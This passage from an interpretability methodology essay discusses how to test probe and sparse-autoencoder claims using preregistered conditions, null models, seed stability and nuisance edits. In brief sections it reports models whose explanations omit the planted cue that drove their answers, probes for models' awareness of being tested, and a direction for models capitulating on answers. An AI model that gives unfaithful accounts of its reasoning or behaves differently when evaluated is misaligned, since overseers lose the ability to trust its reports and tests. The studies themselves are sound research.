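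Calling a representation "context-dependent" can serve the same purpose. If the direction fails on toaster reviews, the researcher may say that it represents sentiment in the context of kettles. This narrower claim is legitimate if the researcher specifies the context and then tests the direction on new kettle reviews. But nothing can refute the claim if the researcher counts only the contexts in which the direction worked.

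### Features that seemed to represent reasoning

Several research groups have used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represent reasoning in language models. They usually pick the features that are much more active on text containing reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to refute claims that such features represent reasoning. They required a genuine reasoning feature to also stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases like "therefore", and to stay active when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic.

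They compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning with 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its average activations on the two sets divided by their pooled standard deviation. They then kept the 100 features with the highest d. In the main experiments they did this for 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, which gave 1,400 candidates. Some of these may be repeats, because they analysed each layer with two datasets.

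Ma and colleagues next tested the candidates with token injection. For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active, then inserted a few of them into the web text. If a feature represents reasoning, adding a "wait" or two shouldn't activate it much. But 614 of the 1,400 candidates showed a large rise in activation, with d of at least 0.8, and another 422 showed a smaller but statistically significant one. The other 364 barely changed. Ma and colleagues label these context-dependent, but they didn't treat this result as enough to call them reasoning features.

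Instead they took up to 20 features from each combination, 248 in all, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. The model received the words and passages that most activated a feature, guessed what the feature was detecting, and wrote two kinds of text to prove that the feature didn't track reasoning. The first kind matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest original passage. The second kind reworded the original reasoning, and counted if activation fell below 5 per cent of that passage's activation. The model stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three counterexamples of each kind.

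Gemini classified all 248 features as responding to something other than reasoning, 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given". The result was the same for another 117 features from three other models.

Ma and colleagues offer a reason to expect this result. Suppose the activation on a piece of reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

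where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty λ for each unit of feature activity. In an idealized version, the penalty shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The varying part has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, so when k is large most of it disappears. For example, with a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 varying directions, the cue keeps 0.75 of its size, or 56 per cent of its squared size. By their bound, the varying part keeps at most about 1.4 per cent of its squared size. Real training is messier, and Ma and colleagues present the model only as motivation for the experiments.

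The 1,036 features that reacted to the insertions may not all be word detectors. A feature left the context-dependent group if its activation rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations under the kind of insertion that affected it most, and a feature that truly represented reasoning might respond that much to "therefore". Those features were also not tested against the counterexamples. The score of zero out of 248 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same procedure would pass a feature that does track its concept, because a persistent adversary with access to the activations might defeat almost any feature. The procedure therefore needs a positive control, such as a feature for a simple topic that other evidence already supports.

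The study nevertheless leaves little reason to call a feature a reasoning feature just because it separates the two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen this way, and allow that models may spread reasoning over many features. As with the sentiment neuron, that possibility would have to be tested separately.

### Gates fixed before the test

In the preprint *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks whether a model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made the three main models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B) 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Their explanations mentioned the expert only 6.4 per cent of the time in Qwen3-8B and under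 2 per cent in the others. A model might still use the cue internally when it writes the explanation, so Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of this in the activations.

Three standard methods each gave an encouraging number. Eftekharizadeh paired each number with a control that removed the cue's identity but kept as much of the procedure as possible.

| Encouraging result | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
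| A few components seemed to carry much of the cue's effect on the explanation. | Random components of the same kind from the same layers, plus a check that the effect is large enough to measure. | The effect was 1.85 times that of the random components and 0.57 times its own spread. Both figures had to reach 2.0. |
| Copying activations from the answering step into the explaining step moved the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194. | Activations from a run in which the cue named a different option. | These moved the probabilities by 0.189, almost as much. |
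| A direction recovered which option the cue had named, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.94 and 0.97. | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels. | In Llama-3.2-3B, it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect of removing the real direction. |

Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules for the recovered direction before opening the test data. The rules used θ, the effect of an intervention along the cue direction, and θ₀, the effect along a control direction, both on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. The interval for θ had to exclude zero. Gate A required the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for |θ₀|/|θ| to be below 0.50, so that the control could account for less than half of the effect. Gate B required the interval for θ₀ to lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

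None of the three main models satisfied these rules. In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the clearest effect was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, 0.0028, which exceeded that of random directions with a realistic spread in all three repetitions. A researcher using only that control would have reported a success. The scrambled-label control overturned that result because its direction came from the same fitting procedure and so had any properties that procedure tends to produce.

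A numerical condition fixed in advance can still have almost no chance of refuting a claim. Gate B, for example, allowed control effects up to 0.10, about 35 times the largest cue effect in the study, and every model passed it every time.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass for one of the two kinds of intervention. Eftekharizadeh reported this without changing the rules, but also measured the size of each edit. The edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled-label direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which could explain the difference.

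The study also includes a positive control. In earlier work with a different cue, the component method found 24 of 476 components that together recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer. The method can therefore find a large effect, but it may miss effects as small as those in the explanations. For this reason, Eftekharizadeh treats a failure as "not established" and doesn't conclude that the models' explanations make no use of the cue. This verdict is weaker than Popper's refutation, but it is right when the claim is that a model uses something somewhere and the experiment covers only a few places.

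### Exploration and new data

Researchers often can't state in advance what would refute a claim because they don't yet have one. Someone reading through the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder doesn't know which concepts will turn up. If every study had to begin with a hypothesis and a threshold, researchers would miss many findings worth testing.

But exploration and testing can use different data. The researcher explores one set of reviews with as many metrics as they like, then writes the condition and applies it once to reviews they have not used. Eftekharizadeh divided 2,116 questions into 202 for development, 298 for choosing the remaining settings and 1,616 for the final test. The software prevented completed test runs from being repeated. On the 298 questions, removing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero, which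 might have been reported as a finding if there had been no final test. On the test questions, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) create new data for the test. They find the images that most strongly activate a neuron in an image network, use a second model to propose concepts that those images share, and generate new pictures of each concept with an image generator. For one neuron, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both fitted the original images that suggested them, but the new pictures gave an activation rate of 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

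To preregister a study, a researcher deposits a dated plan, including the refutation condition, before the test, so that others can see which came first. Psychologists and medical researchers adopted the practice partly because they had seen how many defensible choices an analyst can make after looking at the data. Preregistration is weaker evidence in interpretability, where someone with a downloaded model can run the experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards. The evidence is stronger if another person holds the test reviews, or writes them after the researcher has deposited the plan. For finished studies, Mechanistic Validity asks authors to disclose that a condition is retrospective, and suggests the wording "retrospectively well-supported, not prospectively falsifiable".

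Testing on new data protects against patterns that arose by chance, but not against a fault that both datasets share. If cheerful wording and favourable verdicts occur together in 95 per cent of the discovery reviews, they will occur together about as often in a random sample held back from the same collection. A direction that tracks cheerful wording will pass a test on that sample too, so the researcher has to choose test reviews that have one without the other.

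## Checking the measurement against chance and repeated runs

The condition for the sentiment claim assumed that a direction unrelated to the customer's verdict would rank about half the pairs of reviews correctly. The chance level is often harder to work out, because researchers usually search many layers, directions or features for whatever best separates happy reviews from unhappy ones. Such a search can find something that separates them even in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers so need to know what the same search returns when there is nothing to find, and whether a second run gives a similar answer.

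### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

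*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this story and adds a machine learning counterpart. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random, untrained weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Several of the directions correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

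The correlations may be luck, but the probe probably succeeds because even a network with random weights turns similar words into similar numbers. A review containing "dreadful" therefore produces different numbers from one containing "delightful". The probe learns from the labels which numbers go with which sentiment, so the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

The paper sorts the ways in which an interpretability finding can fail into four kinds:

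- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular data, settings or random seed, or comes from running many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when someone looks for a single line and the network uses a curve.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: someone measures decodability, for example, and reports that the network computes the concept.

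The uncorrected correlations in the random BERT are an example of estimation error. Taking the probe's accuracy as a sign that the network computes sentiment would be the mismatch error.

### Comparing the result with a null model

A null model is a comparison system known to lack what the researcher claims to have found. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

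Suppose a probe trained on the real model classifies 84 per cent of new reviews correctly. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on 99 copies of the network with different random weights, and 4 of them reach 84 per cent or more. Then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. If training had made no difference, the real model would be one of 100 similar networks, and its result would land in the top five about 5 per cent of the time. The 1 added to each count is the real model. Because of it, p can't fall below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random copies, so getting p below 0.05 takes at least 20 copies.

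*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to the ordinary, trained BERT, with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. The probes' accuracy in this experiment was therefore no evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, though, because the gap between trained and random networks widened in the later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence favours any method that merely picks up individual words.

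The same test gave a different result for parts of speech, where BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks. The researchers also tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. This time the null models kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to words before its first layer, and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Much of the information about location was therefore already in the embeddings.

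### Choosing the null

Whether a result is surprising can depend on which null it is compared with. *The Dead Salmons* lists several nulls that are easy to build and suit different questions about the sentiment direction.

| Null or comparison | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the reviews | Would the method find an equally good direction for labels that mean nothing? |
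| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the reviews | Did training make sentiment easier to recover? |
| Random weights above the embeddings | The trained word vectors | Do the layers add anything to what the words already carry? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Is the finding about particular neurons, or would any set of axes do? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the training so far | At what stage of training did the result appear? |

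A partly trained checkpoint is a comparison rather than a true null, because the network may already have learned about sentiment. The shuffled-label test is the easiest to pass. A BERT with random weights would probably pass it with a large enough sample, because its activations carry information about words.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) traces the use of random labels in work on probes to John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control tasks from 2019. Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a powerful probe might score well by memorizing its training data. They assigned each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent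 on the control, and a linear probe scores 93 and 70. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 23 points, compared with 5 for the large probe, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network.

A score clearly above the right null shows only that a direction carries information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied directions that predict whether a language model will give in and change its answer. The lowest of the three directions' scores, 0.632, was well above the scores for shuffled labels, but removing that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but these results are a good reason to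 report the size of an effect along with its p-value.

### Testing thousands of features at once

If a researcher tests 10,000 features for a link with sentiment at the 0.05 level and none is linked, about 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 will pass anyway. If 100 of the features are linked to sentiment and all of them pass, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass too, so about 83 per cent of the discoveries will be false.

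The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then has to reach p = 0.000005, which would take at least 199,999 null models. Another method needs far fewer: compare the real network's best score among all 10,000 features with the best score from each null model. The 99 null models are then enough, because each had the same 10,000 chances to produce a high score by luck.

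Someone who wants a list of promising features can tolerate a few false discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep their expected share of the list below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the features with the k smallest p-values. With 10,000 features and q = 0.1, accepting 100 requires the hundredth p-value to be at most 0.001.

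Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the same share with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without looking at the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the real features and their knockoffs together, and calculated for each feature j

W_j = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

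A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with W below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones lie above t. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews to test the 512 most active features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features, of which one would expect at most about 13 to be false.

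Enkhbayar also concludes that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A feature can go unselected because the test is too weak to detect it, or because another feature carries the same information. The guarantee for the selected features also depends on how realistic the knockoffs are. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but sparse autoencoder features are often exactly zero. The paper also reports results from a single random seed.

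### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has a direction and an activation pattern, which determines when the feature is active. Researchers usually judge these features to be meaningful because they reconstruct the activations well, people can describe them, and they help to predict or edit what the model does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this evidence can distinguish meaningful features from largely random ones.

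One test of sparse autoencoders used artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as seems to happen in real models. All four types of autoencoder tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common ones, since learning a feature that rarely appears does little to improve an autoencoder's reconstruction.

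No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used baselines there. In one, the directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In another, the activation patterns came from fixed random weights. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, started with random directions and let them move, provided that each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The soft-frozen baseline came close to the fully trained autoencoders:

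| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| A language model can predict from a feature's description when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A concept can be predicted from very few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

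These results are a strong reason not to use such scores as proof that a feature is real. If a researcher's only evidence for a "positive sentiment" feature is that its description scores 0.90, that evidence is weak, because a dictionary held close to its random starting point averages almost the same score.

Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the evaluations, and the results don't show that the trained features are meaningless. Directions that stay "close to random" can also still change substantially in training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. The baselines with completely fixed parts often did worse. Fixed directions explained only 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. All the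 baselines also learned from the activations of a trained language model, so they test what the autoencoder adds but not whether the model itself represents the concept.

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard benchmarks five times on one unchanged autoencoder, trained on the same model and layer that Korznikov and colleagues mainly used. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it reached 0.035 for single-feature prediction or 0.016 for descriptions. By this rough guide, the trained autoencoders' lead of 0.03 is reliable for descriptions but could be noise for prediction.

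Chanin trained four similar variants of one autoencoder, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance. On many of the others, the best variant changed with the random seed. Two of the benchmarks could give autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained.

### Repeating the search with another seed

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. A claim about a particular direction requires a reliable measurement, though a reliable measurement may still measure the wrong thing.

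Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. The autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

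The unstable features were less important to the model. They were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for those features' lower activity.

But the unstable features were much more reproducible as a group, with those from one run lying in nearly the same subspace (a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions) as those from another. Many pairs of lines can span the same plane, and each run may find a different pair. To test whether this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane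 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

A researcher who finds a "positive sentiment" feature should retrain the autoencoder several times. If the feature keeps disappearing but the subspace around it reappears, the claim should be about the subspace. Measuring stability also made it possible to detect a failure that could not be seen from feature descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared across runs fell sharply, although language models could still describe many of the features accurately.

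The choice of data can make results unstable, just as the seed can. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined this instability in circuits using the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and reruns the whole analysis. They did this 100 times and compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33. The circuits varied considerably with the resampled data, the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method, partly because a component's effect differed widely between inputs of the same kind, even when Méloux and colleagues calculated it exactly. A researcher can bootstrap the sentiment probe by refitting it on 100 resampled sets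 of reviews and reporting how well the directions agree.

### Changing the prompt

To study whether language models can tell when they are being tested, some researchers average the activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. They treat the result as a direction for awareness of being tested, and score the model by how well this direction separates new examples. The method doesn't specify how a prompt should announce a test. Noël examined this choice, which bootstrapping the reviews would never vary.

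Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same task text inside all of them. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gave 36 directions for each model. Two directions made with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four models from one family, larger models appeared more aware of being tested with 21 of the 36 pairs and less aware with the other 15. Two published studies had disagreed on this question, and both of their results fell within the range Noël found.

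Noël then used generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that splits the variation in scores by source. For k pairs of framings and n sets of tasks, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×framing/k + V_model×task/n + V_rest/(kn)),

where each V is the variance from one source. The important term is V_model×framing, which is large when different framings put the models in a different order. Differences between the models themselves accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the total variance. With one pair of framings and one set of tasks, reliability was 0.018. The square root of this, about 0.13, is roughly how well such a score would correlate with a model's average over all framings and tasks. Adding tasks without limit would raise reliability only to 0.021, while adding framings without limit would raise it to 0.541. If models really differ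 as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80.

Chance alone also produced high scores, partly because the method reports the score from the best layer. Noël randomly swapped the labels within pairs of prompts and rebuilt the directions, which made them meaningless. These directions still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

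The exact reliability figures come from only four models. In two other model families, the figures varied but stayed well below 0.80. Noël doesn't claim that models are unaware of being tested. The finding about framings applies to the sentiment direction. A researcher who found that direction by placing "A customer wrote:" before every review should find it again with other openings, and with none, before calling it a property of the model.

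### Planting a signal of known size

Null models show how often a method finds an effect that isn't there, and a positive control shows whether it can detect a real one. A researcher can check both more precisely by planting effects of known size, including zero. For the sentiment probe, they could shuffle the labels, pick a random direction, and shift the activations of the reviews now labelled positive along it. If scores along that direction follow a bell curve, a classifier using only those scores will get about 60 per cent of reviews right after a shift of half a standard deviation, and about 69 per cent after a shift of one standard deviation. With no shift, the probe should get 50 per cent of new reviews right. If it gets many more right, information about the labels is leaking into the test.

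Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, calibrated a method in this way before applying it to language models. They wanted to know whether a model's activation for "walk" as a verb is simply a part for "walk" plus a part for verbs, or also contains something specific to the combination. If M is the average activation for a word in a given class, the specific part is

M − overall average − word part − class part.

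The method estimated each part separately on two halves of the data and kept only what the halves agreed on, which removes noise. When parts of known size were put directly into a set of activations, the method recovered them almost exactly. When a part was truly zero, the method reported an effect about 5 per cent of the time, as expected with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Houghton and colleagues also planted effects earlier, in the artificial language they used to train small networks. In some versions of the language, nothing was specific to any combination of word and class. The method still found a small specific part in 45 per cent of the widest networks that could compute nonlinear functions. On its own, this result would suggest a false-alarm rate nine times too high. Because the method had passed the direct test, they could conclude that the networks had developed the specific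 part during training. An effect planted in the training data can't calibrate a method on its own, since no one knows in advance what the network will learn from it.

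## Ruling out other concepts that would give the same result

A direction can outperform every null model and reappear with every random seed, yet track a review's politeness rather than its sentiment, because neither check compares sentiment with other concepts. To distinguish the two, researchers need reviews in which sentiment and politeness vary independently. If the score stays the same when only the politeness changes, they have what psychologists call discriminant evidence.

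### Two scores with the same accuracy

Accuracy can't supply this evidence, and Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why with a small example. Let T be 1 if the customer's verdict is favourable and 0 if it isn't. Let N be a nuisance, a property distinct from T that may be correlated with it. Here N is 1 if the wording is polite. One score equals T and the other equals T + 0.5N:

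| Review | T | N | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude complaint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite complaint | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rude praise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Polite praise | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. Both scores have a perfect AUROC of 1 because they rank all praise above all complaints. But if someone rewrites a rude complaint politely, only the second score changes.

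The difference matters when scores are noisy, as real scores are. Suppose the second score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the retailer's program alerts staff whenever the score falls below 0.75. The program will miss about 0.1 per cent of rude complaints and 16 per cent of polite ones. If nine complaints in ten are rude, it will still catch 98 per cent of complaints overall, and nobody would suspect from that figure that it misses so many polite ones.

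### Rewriting only the food

Klein measured how much real probes depend on a nuisance. The study used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four combinations of target and nuisance. Each combination had 70 standard probes, which differed in layer, fitting method and settings. In the main experiment, the nuisance agreed with the target in 90 per cent of the training texts.

To test a probe, Klein changed the nuisance in a text, left the target alone, and calculated

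sensitivity = average change in score / (average score of positives − average score of negatives).

A sensitivity of 0 means that changing the nuisance causes no net change in the score, and a sensitivity of 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the target class would. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

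| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

With Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the opposite class, and with some probes most of the way. All of these probes also responded to the service. Among the most accurate probes for restaurant reviews, rewriting the opinion of the service moved the score by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, while sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A researcher who checks only that the score responds to its target will therefore miss the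 problem. AUROC did not predict the problem either, since the more accurate probes were more sensitive to the nuisance in some settings and less sensitive in others.

The result depends on the edits. Crowd workers had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest, for example replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" to remove a negation. Klein kept an edit only if two language models, which weren't told which text was edited, both judged the target unchanged. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so editing alone can't explain most of the larger shifts.

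The two Amazon settings show that the dependence comes from correlations in the probes' training data. Negation occurs in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones. Writers refer to themselves about equally often in both, so "I" and "my" carry almost no information about sentiment. But when Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with sentiment 90 per cent of the time, the probes relied on the first person, whose correlation with sentiment existed only in the training data, at least as much as on negation. When the training data had no such correlation, the net effect nearly vanished for the biographies and Amazon reviews. It shrank to between 0.02 and 0.28 for the restaurant reviews with Qwen, but individual reviews still moved by a typical 0.25, some up and some down. Balancing the data had removed a consistent bias, but the score still depended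 on food. One likely reason is that the directions for service and food lie close together in the activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83.

Klein lists several limits. Each setting tests only one named nuisance. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately, and two further language models rated 12 to 22 per cent of the accepted negation edits as faulty, usually because the edit had changed the opinion. Only 86 of the 210 food edits passed the filter, and the size of the food effect depends on the filter, though the ranking of the probes mostly doesn't. The study covers linear probes on two fairly small models, and it tests what information in the text a probe's score tracks, not how the model uses that information.

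If researchers have labels for the nuisance, they can reduce the problem without writing any edits. Klein chose among probes by their AUROC on cases where target and nuisance disagreed, such as good service with bad food. The candidates included probes fitted after removing the directions along which the nuisance varied within each class. For the biographies with Qwen, this method cut sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.03 with almost no loss of AUROC. For the restaurant reviews, it only halved sensitivity, from 0.69 to 0.34. However, a high AUROC on the disagreeing cases can't validate a probe, because a score that followed the nuisance in reverse would also rank them perfectly.

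### Horses without pastures

Probes for image networks have the same weakness. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each object they also built a deliberately wrong probe. They trained the wrong "horse" probe, for example, only on pictures without horses, to separate those that the ordinary probe had misclassified as horse pictures from others. On average, the wrong probes still detected their objects with 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones, and the directions of the wrong and ordinary probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62.

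This comparison probably overstates the case. The ordinary probe chose the second probe's training pictures, so the second was in effect trained to imitate the first, and the two would be somewhat similar even if the first had found a good direction for horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid this problem in another test, which put the objects on random backgrounds. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, where chance is 50. Only about 16 per cent of the evidence for an object came from the part of the picture that contained it. The "building" probe often relied on the top corners, apparently because it was detecting sky. Pasting an object onto a strange background may also disrupt the network in other ways. A placebo edit, such as moving a horse from one pasture to another, would show how much of the fall comes from that disruption.

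*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from plain to striped, and checks whether the features that had been matched to "striped" switch on. Larger dictionaries contained features that fitted the human labels better, but those features tended to respond worse to these changes.

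### Clean features with side effects

Klein tested one nuisance at a time, whereas Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, labelled every text for four concepts, so that each served as a nuisance for the others. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences that varied in sentiment, tense, voice (active or passive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how often two concepts coincided, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models.

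The features looked well separated by the usual correlational measures. Most predicted only one of the four concepts, though each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, raised it to five times its highest normal activation, and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts changed. They defined selectivity as the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the summed changes in all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. For a "positive sentiment" feature with a selectivity of 0.29, the eight values of the other three concepts would together change 3.4 times as much as sentiment, or about 43 per cent as much each on average.

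When Mueller and colleagues raised two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between features didn't explain the spillover. Each feature changed several concepts by itself. Some of this may come from pushing a feature so far beyond its normal range, and the test used four concepts in generated sentences, which are very different from ordinary text. A feature may still detect sentiment in the input, since it can respond to one concept and affect several when someone changes it. But even if a feature correlates cleanly with sentiment, a researcher can't infer that changing it will change sentiment alone.

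### A feature with holes in it

A feature can respond to too little as well as too much, and the usual way of checking features is poorly suited to detecting this. Reading the fifty texts on which a feature is most active gives information about its precision, the share of those texts that show the concept, but not about its recall, the share of all texts showing the concept on which the feature is active.

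Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied recall using an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and an ordinary probe classified it correctly. A second feature, active only on variants of "short", carried that information instead. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

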